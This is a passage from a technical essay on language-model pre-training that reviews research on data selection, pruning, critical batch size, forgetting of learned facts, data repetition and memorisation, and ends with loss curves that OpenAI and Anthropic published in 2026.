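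Skipping tokens that are already learned or unpredictable probably explains only part of this gain. The comparison models were trained without the reference text, some of which came from GPT models. The reference model's scores favoured tokens typical of that text, so the main model may have learned more of the style and content that raise test scores. When Lin and colleagues used the method without high-quality reference text, the average gain on tests was at most 3.3%.

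Later work has tried to reduce the compute needed for the reference model or do without it. *ESLM* (2025) identifies training a good reference model as the main bottleneck in Rho-1. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) replaces the reference model with in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input without changing its parameters. *ssToken* (2025) reports that selection with a reference model clearly beats training on all the data but calls for more practical versions. The last two papers concern fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for particular tasks, so they provide little evidence about long pre-training runs.

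Wang and colleagues tested selection during pre-training on a model with 290 million parameters. They first trained a reference model and estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. They then restarted from step 2,000 and gave more weight to passages with many tokens that the model would normally learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. In another test, they adjusted the mix throughout a run of 5 billion tokens, according to how much each passage's loss was likely to fall next. This made training about 12% faster.

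That is a small gain next to the factor of 18 for clothing pictures. One likely reason is that a passage contains tokens of every kind, so choosing whole passages can't isolate the useful ones. A text corpus prepared for pre-training probably also contains fewer outright errors than a set of web pictures with automatic labels. These results come from small models and short runs, so the gain could be larger or smaller in a run of several trillion tokens.

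### How the value of an example changes

The ranking of examples also depends on how much data the model already has. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, define an example's value as the fall in test loss from adding it to a random dataset of k other examples. On average over many such datasets, they found that

value ≈ c/k^α

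where each example has its own c and its own exponent α. There is no floor, because the value of any example should shrink to zero as the dataset grows. Some examples have a negative c and make the model worse.

In their first experiment, Covert and colleagues measured the value of 1,000 film reviews for a simple classifier that judges whether a review is positive. They used ten dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000, and averaged 1,000 measurements for each review at each size. The formula explained almost 99% of the variation in the averages.

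The exponents were typically between 1 and 1.5. This matches the ordinary loss curve, where the marginal gain falls with an exponent of β + 1, so these exponents correspond to values of β between 0 and 0.5.

When the value of examples falls with different exponents, their ranking can change as the dataset grows. Suppose one example is worth twice as much as another when the dataset has 100 examples, and their exponents are 1.5 and 1. At 400 examples they are worth the same, and at 10,000 the first is worth only a fifth as much as the second. For a simple classifier, examples far from the boundary between the two classes lost value fastest. A small dataset of these clear cases is enough to place the boundary roughly, and after that only borderline cases help refine it.

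Covert and colleagues tested this by choosing 20 photographs to add to a dataset. Photographs chosen for a dataset of 100 raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for random ones. Adding the same 20 to a dataset of 1,000 raised accuracy by only 0.05 points, about as much as adding random photographs. Photographs chosen for the larger dataset raised it by 0.17 points.

All these models were small, and the formula became less accurate beyond about 2,500 examples. It also gives an example's value in a random dataset, so it ignores overlap between particular examples. Two passages that state the same fact may each be valuable alone, but the second adds little once the model has learned the fact from the first. Measuring values this way requires many training runs with and without each example, which is impractical for a large language model.

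### Can pruning beat the power law?

If most examples in a large dataset add little, removing them should make the loss fall faster per example. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) calculated how much faster it would fall for a perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With random examples, the perceptron's error falls in inverse proportion to their number. Each new example narrows down the boundary's position less than the one before, because a growing share of examples lie far from where the boundary could still be.

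Sorscher and colleagues then ranked the examples by their distance from the true boundary and kept only the closest, which are the hardest. When they kept a fixed fraction, the error at first fell exponentially with the number of examples kept, but then returned to the old power law. To sustain the exponential decline, they had to keep a smaller fraction as the dataset grew. They also found signs of faster-than-power-law decline in image classifiers.

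The best choice again depended on the amount of data. With plenty of examples it was best to keep the hard ones, but with few examples it was better to keep the easy ones, which teach the network the basic pattern. The same was true for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

Data can still have diminishing returns despite an exponential curve of this kind, because the horizontal axis counts only the examples that remain after pruning. Someone still has to collect and rank the full dataset, which has to grow much faster than the pruned one. Pruning can therefore save training time when text is plentiful, but it can't make up for a shortage of text.

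Beating the power law by pruning data also requires a good ranking of the examples. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and most did poorly. The best ones needed a lot of computation and a label for every picture, so they developed a method that needed less computation and no labels, and it did about as well. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example generally break down when they keep 30% of the data or less. As a dataset grows, pruning eventually has to be at least that heavy, so the paper concludes that these methods can't beat the power law.

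In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) ranked passages by their perplexity under a small language model with 125 million parameters, then used the ranking to choose half of the text for training models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, which combines many curated sources, while the middle half worked best for Dolma, which comes mostly from web pages.

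| Text and model size | Gain in average test score | Reduction in steps to match the unpruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | 1.89 | 1.31 times |
| Pile, 3 billion | 2.04 | 1.45 times |
| Dolma, 1 billion | 1.51 | 1.29 times |
| Dolma, 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.14 times |

The scores are percentages adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. When the smaller model trained five times as long, the gain on the Pile stayed about the same, at 1.74, but the gain on Dolma dropped to 0.84.

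Pruning raised the loss on the original text. For the 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity on held-out text from the Pile rose from 7.83 to 8.51, an increase of about 0.08 nats in the loss. On Dolma the loss rose by about 0.06 nats. The models trained on pruned data did better on tests because they had learned from a different mix of text, not because they had moved faster down the same loss curve. A developer who judged the pruned data by loss on the original text would have rejected it.

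### Gradients and the critical batch size

Learning from one example also helps less with the others as training continues. An example's gradient lists how steeply its loss changes with each parameter. The optimiser averages the gradients over a batch and uses the result to adjust the parameters. Part of each gradient gives an adjustment that would lower the loss on most other examples too, while the rest is specific to that example.

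*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced a measure of this balance, the gradient noise scale. If G is the average gradient over all examples and V is the total variance of the single-example gradients around it, the simplest version is

noise scale = V/|G|²

Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to V/B. The noise scale is therefore the batch size at which the random part of the batch's gradient is as strong as the shared part. If G has length 1 and V is 1,000, the noise scale is 1,000 examples. If G then shrinks to half its length while V stays the same, the noise scale rises to 4,000.

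Measuring it takes almost no extra computation when many machines share a batch. Each machine calculates the gradient for its own part of the batch, and then the machines average their results. Comparing the gradient's length before and after averaging gives estimates of both V and |G|².

The noise scale also explains the trade-off between steps and tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used. In a simplified model of the loss, and with the best learning rate for each batch size, one step with a batch of B makes this share of the progress of a noise-free step:

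1/(1 + noise scale/B)

A run therefore needs S_min · (1 + noise scale/B) steps. Multiplying by B gives the amount of data it needs, S_min · (B + noise scale), which can't fall below S_min times the noise scale. Putting both into the formula for the trade-off gives exactly 1. The critical batch size, where a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data, then equals the noise scale.

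As the loss falls, the part of the gradient that examples share generally weakens relative to the differences between them, so larger batches become useful. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of noise-scale measurements, finds that models of different widths have roughly the same noise scale at the same loss. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) finds that the noise itself also grows as the parameters move away from their starting values.

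Developers already increase the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Llama 3's batch size grew from 4 to 16 million tokens, and MiniMax-01's grew from 16 to 128 million. The developers chose these schedules by hand.

The link between the noise scale and the critical batch size was weak in practice. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in all directions. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, and their loss curves far more in some directions than in others. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They started several short runs from saved copies of the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, training each run for 2 billion tokens with a different batch size. They defined the critical batch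 size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate. Merrill and colleagues used their measurements to train a 1-billion-parameter model that started with small batches and doubled them twice. This model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

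Other studies compare whole runs of different lengths. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues found in *Power Lines* (2025) that the critical batch size grows as a power law in the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the trade-off between steps and batch size changes with the token budget but hardly at all with model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.47 from earlier work, so training on ten times as many tokens roughly triples the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether this growth is compatible with the levelling-off they saw within a run.

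A large critical batch size means that a model late in training can combine millions of tokens into one step and learn almost as much as it would from many smaller steps. Those tokens may still contain new information.

### When gains on some tokens cancel losses on others

In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied how conflict between examples affects the loss. They trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and analysed two OLMo models. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve followed a steep, nearly straight line and then a much flatter one. They call this change loss deceleration.

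| Model | Step of the slowdown | Loss at the slowdown | Exponent afterwards | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

Larger models slow down at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. With an exponent of 0.013, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.9%, and with 0.053 it lowers it by 3.6%.

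These exponents describe the whole loss, so they can't be compared with β. The three-term formula also predicts part of the difference between models, because a small model has a larger capacity term. If the data term is 0.3 nats, the refit's constants imply that the exponent for the whole loss is about 0.03 for a model with 14 million parameters and 0.05 for one with 7 billion. But a constant floor would bend the curve gradually, so it doesn't explain a fairly abrupt slowdown so early in training.

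To find the cause, Mircea and colleagues compared each token's loss at one step with its loss after twice as many steps. They defined destructive interference as

D = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes

Suppose that the losses on two tokens fall by 0.4 and 0.3 nats, while those on two others rise by 0.3 and 0.2. The changes add up to a fall of 0.2, but their sizes add up to 1.2, so D is 1 − 0.2/1.2, or about 0.83. If all four losses had fallen, D would be zero. The change in average loss is the average size of the changes multiplied by 1 − D, so we can tell whether a slowdown happens because the losses on individual tokens change less or because more of the changes cancel out.

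Around the slowdown, the average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which accounts for a 1.5-fold reduction in progress. Over the same period D, the share of the changes that cancel out, rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the share that didn't cancel fell from 50% to 5%, a tenfold reduction. Mircea and colleagues call this state zero-sum learning. The model still changes its predictions for individual tokens a lot, but improvements on some tokens are almost entirely offset by worse predictions on others.

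The calculation shows that gains on some tokens are offset by losses on others, but it can't establish on its own that conflict between examples causes the slowdown. Any model close to its lowest possible average loss will show the same pattern, because further changes can help some tokens only by harming others. Random fluctuations from a high learning rate also cancel out in the average. Comparing training steps that are far apart removes some of this noise, but perhaps not all.

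The gradients provide more direct evidence of interference between tokens. The gradients of different tokens became more opposed as the slowdown approached. After the slowdown, each token's change in loss closely matched the change predicted from its gradient. The interference was weaker in larger models, probably because they have more parameters that can change to lower the loss on one token without raising it on another. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a training method that directly reduced this interference could lower the loss without a larger model.

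## What one exposure to an example teaches, and what repetition adds

Training on an example lowers the loss on that example far more than on other text, partly because the model memorizes it. If Chinchilla trained on one more passage of 1,000 tokens and its loss on that passage fell by only 0.01 nats per token, that drop would be 500 million times as large as the average drop on new text.

### How a model learns an invented fact

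Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learn individual facts by using invented ones. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and added the passages to the usual batches of 4 million tokens. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared ten times, worded differently each time. The remaining forty appeared once.

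To measure learning, the researchers wrote 15 incomplete sentences for each passage and tracked the log-probability the model assigned to the right ending. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine statements from different parts of the passage.

The log-probability rose soon after each exposure, then fell until the next one. The rise was largest for the copied sentences, smaller for the paraphrases and smallest for the sentences that combined statements. A single exposure therefore teaches more than the exact wording. Identical repeats produced larger rises than reworded ones on all three kinds of sentence, but the model forgot what it learned from them faster. By 1,000 steps after the injections ended, log-probabilities were similar for identical and reworded repeats.

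The gain per exposure was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. It stayed about the same whether the model had already seen 170 billion tokens or 1.5 trillion, even when the learning rate was equal. The loss curve therefore seems more likely to flatten because ordinary text contains less and less that is new to the model than because the model becomes less able to learn new facts.

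### How quickly the gain fades

Chang and colleagues found that the remaining share of the gain from seeing an example falls by a fixed amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure grows tenfold. For the larger model at 500 billion tokens, this drop on copied sentences was 25 percentage points after identical repeats and 21 after paraphrases. According to the fitted lines, roughly a third of the gain remained after 1,500 steps. A straight line against the logarithm of time is logarithmic decay, which reaches zero at a finite point, although the researchers call it a power law.

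For the same checkpoint, the lines reach zero after another 90 to 760 billion tokens, depending on the type of sentence and repetition. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can never learn a fact that appears less often than that, because each gain disappears before the next exposure. That would explain why models do badly on obscure facts. But the measurements cover only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the threshold is extrapolated far beyond the data, and forgetting could level off before the gain reaches zero. Related facts elsewhere in the text could also reinforce what the model learned.

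Ordinary training text shows a similar pattern. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the loss of finished models on each batch of their training data, in the order of training. The models had seen each batch once. Their loss on early batches was close to their loss on unseen text. It was lower on later batches, but this difference shrank as the number of tokens per parameter increased.

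A model that has forgotten an early batch may still have learned a lot from it. Anything it learned that applies to all text lowers the loss on both seen and unseen batches, so comparing the two doesn't measure that learning.

The text a model retains best isn't always the text it saw last. When Bergsma and colleagues cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, models did best on batches from just before the cut, presumably because later batches barely changed the parameters. The researchers then trained ten 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The loss on new code-rich text was lowest when the code-rich training text came at the point of best retention. Within one training set-up, then, better retention went with better performance on new text, but the link was weak across set-ups,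 where models with similar retention could perform differently on new text.

### The worth of repeated text

If a model forgets part of what it learned, a second pass over the same text should help. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* measured how much it helps by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes. The researchers always repeated the whole dataset, reshuffled it after each pass and measured the loss on held-out text.

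In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters were trained on the same number of tokens. One was trained on 178 billion different tokens once, and the other on 44 billion four times. Repetition raised the final loss by only 0.5%, or about 0.01 nats. Results on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four passes.

To describe the decline in value, the researchers replaced the number of tokens in the three-term formula with an effective number:

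D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so the values form a geometric series whose sum approaches a limit. Repeating the data endlessly would add as much as training on R* × U fresh tokens, where R* is a constant. A fit to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

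The table applies the formula to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, using the constants of the C4 fit.

| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Data term (nats) | Data term if all text were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 16 | 22.4 | 14.8 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 56 | 21.2 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| No limit | – | 22.9 | 0.029 | 0 |

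After four passes, the average repeated token is worth 91% of a new one, and after 40 it is worth 36%. On this estimate, repeating the training data could remove more than half of Chinchilla's data term, and most of that gain would come in the first few passes. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the largest runs in the study and assumes that repetition never does harm, even when it stops helping. The fit left out most runs in which the loss rose.

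### When another pass does harm

Models trained on small datasets do get worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and proposed a formula that allows for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

Here repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but each repeat adds an overfitting penalty. The penalty grows with the number of parameters per unique token, so it is greatest for large models trained on small datasets. P is a fitted constant.

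They tested the idea by using three formulas to work out how best to train a model on 500 million unique tokens with a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, then training the recommended models. For their own recommendation, they used a more flexible version of the penalty.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term, repeats count as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
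| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The last model's loss is 0.14 nats lower than the first's. For half the budget, the best choice under the three-term formula was a smaller model trained for eight passes, which reached a perplexity of 18.95. The model chosen with the same formula for twice the compute did worse.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition without assuming a formula for it. To take invented numbers, suppose four passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 3.4 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens then lower the loss as much as 2.4 billion new ones would, so a repeated token is worth 0.8 new tokens on average. In the models they tested, which had 23 to 361 million parameters, tokens in the second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens each.

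The value of repeated tokens then fell faster than the effective-data formula predicts. The average repeated token was worth half a new one after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. The older formula predicts about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which probably explains part of the difference. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass, a result that no effective-data formula can produce.

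Larger models tolerate less repetition when the amount of unique text is fixed. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. But when the amount of unique web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* proves that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning, early passes are worth almost as much as new data, and the total value of repetition levels off at a point that rises with the size of the dataset.

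The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, models trained on web text still did better after 12 passes than after one, but models trained on code did worse.

Developers often repeat only part of their data, which also changes the limits on repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* finds that a model can train on scarce specialised text 15 to 20 times if the rest of the mixture is plentiful general text. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* finds that repeating a moderately sized subset many times harms a model more than repeating a large subset a few times or a small one many times.

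### Falling loss as memorisation

Even the unpredictable booking code 482 can seem learnable when a model trains on the same page twice. If the model has memorized the page by the second pass and gives the code a probability of 0.5, its loss on the code drops from 6.91 nats to 0.69, but it is no better at predicting any other booking code.

From the second pass over the training data onwards, the training loss no longer approximates the loss on new text, so only the loss on held-out text can show whether the model is still learning anything general.

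A small gap between a model's losses on seen and unseen text doesn't prove that it has learned something general. Chai and Xiong trained some models on each chunk of text many times in a row before moving to the next. This nearly closed the gap, but it raised the loss on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing out the repeats. The models had probably forgotten most of the chunks by the end of training.

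In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorise by training models on random data. Such data has no patterns to learn, so any improvement over chance must come from memory. The amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on increasing amounts of text memorised until this capacity was full. With more text, they memorised less of it and began to generalise.

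At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla can store 0.18 bits per training token. The refit predicts a loss of 2.85 bits per token for Chinchilla, so the model could memorise at most about 6% of its text. A model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of text can store 5.4 bits per token, which is nearly all the information that a model with a loss of 3.75 nats (5.41 bits) per token can't predict. Repetition is therefore much more likely to lead to pure memorisation in the small experiment than in a run like Chinchilla's.

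The capacity figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for invented facts. At 0.78 bits, the 300-million-parameter model could store only about a fifth of its corpus, although a model with 1.4 billion parameters could still store all of it. These figures are limits on exact recall, so they are not comparable with estimates of how much information a model absorbs in a single pass.

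### Getting more from a fixed corpus

Better training methods can delay overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. With standard settings, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

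The first change was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters faster and makes it harder for the model to store details that few examples support. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best values here were between 0.8 and 3.2. With these settings, the loss always fell as model size increased, approaching an estimated limit.

The researchers also built an ensemble by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their scores for the next token. Three models with 300 million parameters each already beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One proposed explanation is that each model learns different features of the same data.

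| Method | Estimated lowest loss (nats) | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 |

A data efficiency of 5.17 means the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. The figures for the two improved methods are extrapolated to models of unlimited size and, for ensembles, to an unlimited number of members. Without extrapolation, the best single model was 2.09 times as efficient as the standard method, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was 3.75 times as efficient.

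A small final model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on that text mixed with the original corpus. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

In a repeat of the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the data curves for all three methods had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96 nats. The new methods therefore seem to have the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor, without changing the exponent. At these exponents, using 5.17 times as much data removes about a third of the reducible loss.

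It is uncertain whether the multiple would be as large for a big corpus such as Chinchilla's, which is 7,000 times the size of the main one here. Lovelace and colleagues provide independent support for using strong weight decay, which is one part of the method. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Kim and colleagues also continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that repeated 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% of a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. Weight decay didn't help in that case.

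### Steps or unique text?

Liu and Gore infer from the one-third law that pre-training is limited by the number of training steps, not the supply of unique text. They argue that once a dataset is varied and good enough, further progress may come from more steps, possibly on the same text.

Experiments with repeated text separate the effect of more training steps from the effect of new text, which the runs used to fit the loss curves do not. For the first few passes, the results support the claim that a model can still learn much from text it has already seen. If a second pass helps about as much as new text, the model needed more training rather than more information. The results on invented facts suggest one reason why repetition helps. A single exposure only slightly raises the probability the model gives to a fact, and the gain fades unless the fact comes up again.

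The claim that only steps matter fits later passes less well. It implies that the loss would keep falling as fast as on new text, but repeated tokens become less valuable and the loss eventually rises. Better regularisation delays the rise but doesn't remove the need for more text. Kim and colleagues estimate that training on 200 million tokens would give a loss of 3.17 nats even with unlimited model size and ensembles, compared with a floor of about 1.9 for unlimited text. No method they tried closed this gap of almost 1.3 nats using only the small corpus.

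Liu and Gore could reply that 200 million tokens is not varied enough to meet their condition, but they give no minimum size, which makes the claim hard to refute. The repetition experiments suggest that the number of passes also affects whether a model is limited by training steps or by new text. A model trained for one pass over a large corpus is probably limited by steps, and after perhaps four to ten passes it is increasingly limited by the lack of new text.

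A stronger test would be to train large models for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes, tuning weight decay separately for each dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* made that comparison using models with up to 8.7 billion parameters but did not tune weight decay, and the studies that did tune it used much smaller datasets.

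## What shifts the curve, and what recent frontier models show

Strong weight decay and ensembles lower the loss curve about as much as multiplying the training text by a fixed factor would. An improvement would also make the curve steeper if it reduced the text a model needs by a larger share the longer the model trains.

### A lower coefficient or a larger exponent

A method that is twice as data-efficient gets as much from D tokens as the old method gets from 2D. Its data term is therefore

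B/(2D)^β = (B/2^β)/D^β

Only the coefficient changes, from B to B/2^β. On logarithmic axes, the line for the data term moves down but keeps its slope. A larger exponent makes the line steeper, so the advantage grows with the amount of data.

In this invented example, the old method has a data term of 0.8 nats at 1 billion tokens and an exponent of 0.3. One new method halves the data needed, and another raises the exponent to 0.4.

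| Training tokens | Old method | Half the data needed | Exponent of 0.4 | Data saved by the larger exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | none |
| 10 billion | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 2.2 times |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 4.6 times |
| 1 trillion | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 10 times |

The two new methods perform almost identically at 10 billion tokens, but at 1 trillion the one with the larger exponent is clearly better. A comparison at one scale therefore can't show which kind of improvement a method brings. Even a comparison across scales can mislead, because an error in the estimated loss floor also changes the estimated exponent.

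Most improvements measured across scales seem to lower the coefficient. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs and optimisers barely changed the exponent, and the data curves of Kim and colleagues had nearly the same exponent with all three methods. This fits Liu and Gore's claim that current language models share the same exponents.

### A better optimiser

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimiser in 2024. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole, whereas Adam adjusts each parameter separately. It takes a running average of recent gradients, which a few directions usually dominate, and rescales it to make the update about equally strong in every direction.

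*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), by researchers at Moonshot AI, found that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW, a common version of Adam, with about 52% of the compute. In the fitted power laws relating loss to compute, the exponents were almost equal (−0.052 for Muon and −0.054 for AdamW), so nearly all of the advantage is in the coefficient. These fits have no floor, which makes the small difference between the exponents hard to interpret.

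The saving may be smaller when researchers tune both optimisers equally well. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned each optimiser separately and found that Muon and similar methods made training about 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If these methods gave the loss curve a larger exponent, the speedup would grow with scale.

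### Better data and better models from 2019 to 2025

Changes to the training text seem to have saved more compute than changes to the models, at least in small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run.

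They ranked the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would favour models trained on the corpus most like it. At the largest budget, better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better models improved it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, compute efficiency improved by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year.

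The 2019 corpus contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The later corpora come from much larger collections of web pages, and their makers filter the pages more carefully, for example with a classifier that predicts which ones will improve a model.

These results may not carry over to large models. The largest training budget was about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's, and Patel and Han suggest that a small model gains more from careful filtering because it has less room for useless text than a large one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long run has to repeat it more often. If Patel and Han are right, the factor of 12 would shrink with scale.

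The factor of 3.7 probably understates the value of better models for a different reason. Many design changes keep large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These changes save nothing in a small run that would have worked anyway, but without them a developer might not be able to do a large run at all.

### Loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes log-perplexity as a common measure of progress, partly so that developers can agree on safety limits. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. The figures are for base models, which have finished pre-training but not the later stages. The main later stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training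 strengthens whatever earned a reward.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model. If these figures are in nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave the correct token rose from 0.37 to 0.40 and then to 0.47.

Anthropic replied in December with its own curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling study, presented it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists values from both companies in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

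| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
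| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower loss numbers therefore don't mean that its models predict better. The ability scores aren't strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

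The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell slowly until early 2026 and then much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, fits two connected straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit leaves out the unreleased model. The factor of seven is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

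Anthropic's curve bends less. Its loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, which had a loss of 0.250. From then until the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. Even that may overstate the speedup, because a released model appears on the chart some time after its training ended, and an unreleased one may appear sooner.

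### Loss against date

Neither curve tests whether loss falls as a power law in training steps, because each point on the chart comes from the end of a different loss curve. The power law describes how loss falls when a developer trains for longer and changes nothing else. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had more than three years to change its models, training text, methods and budgets.

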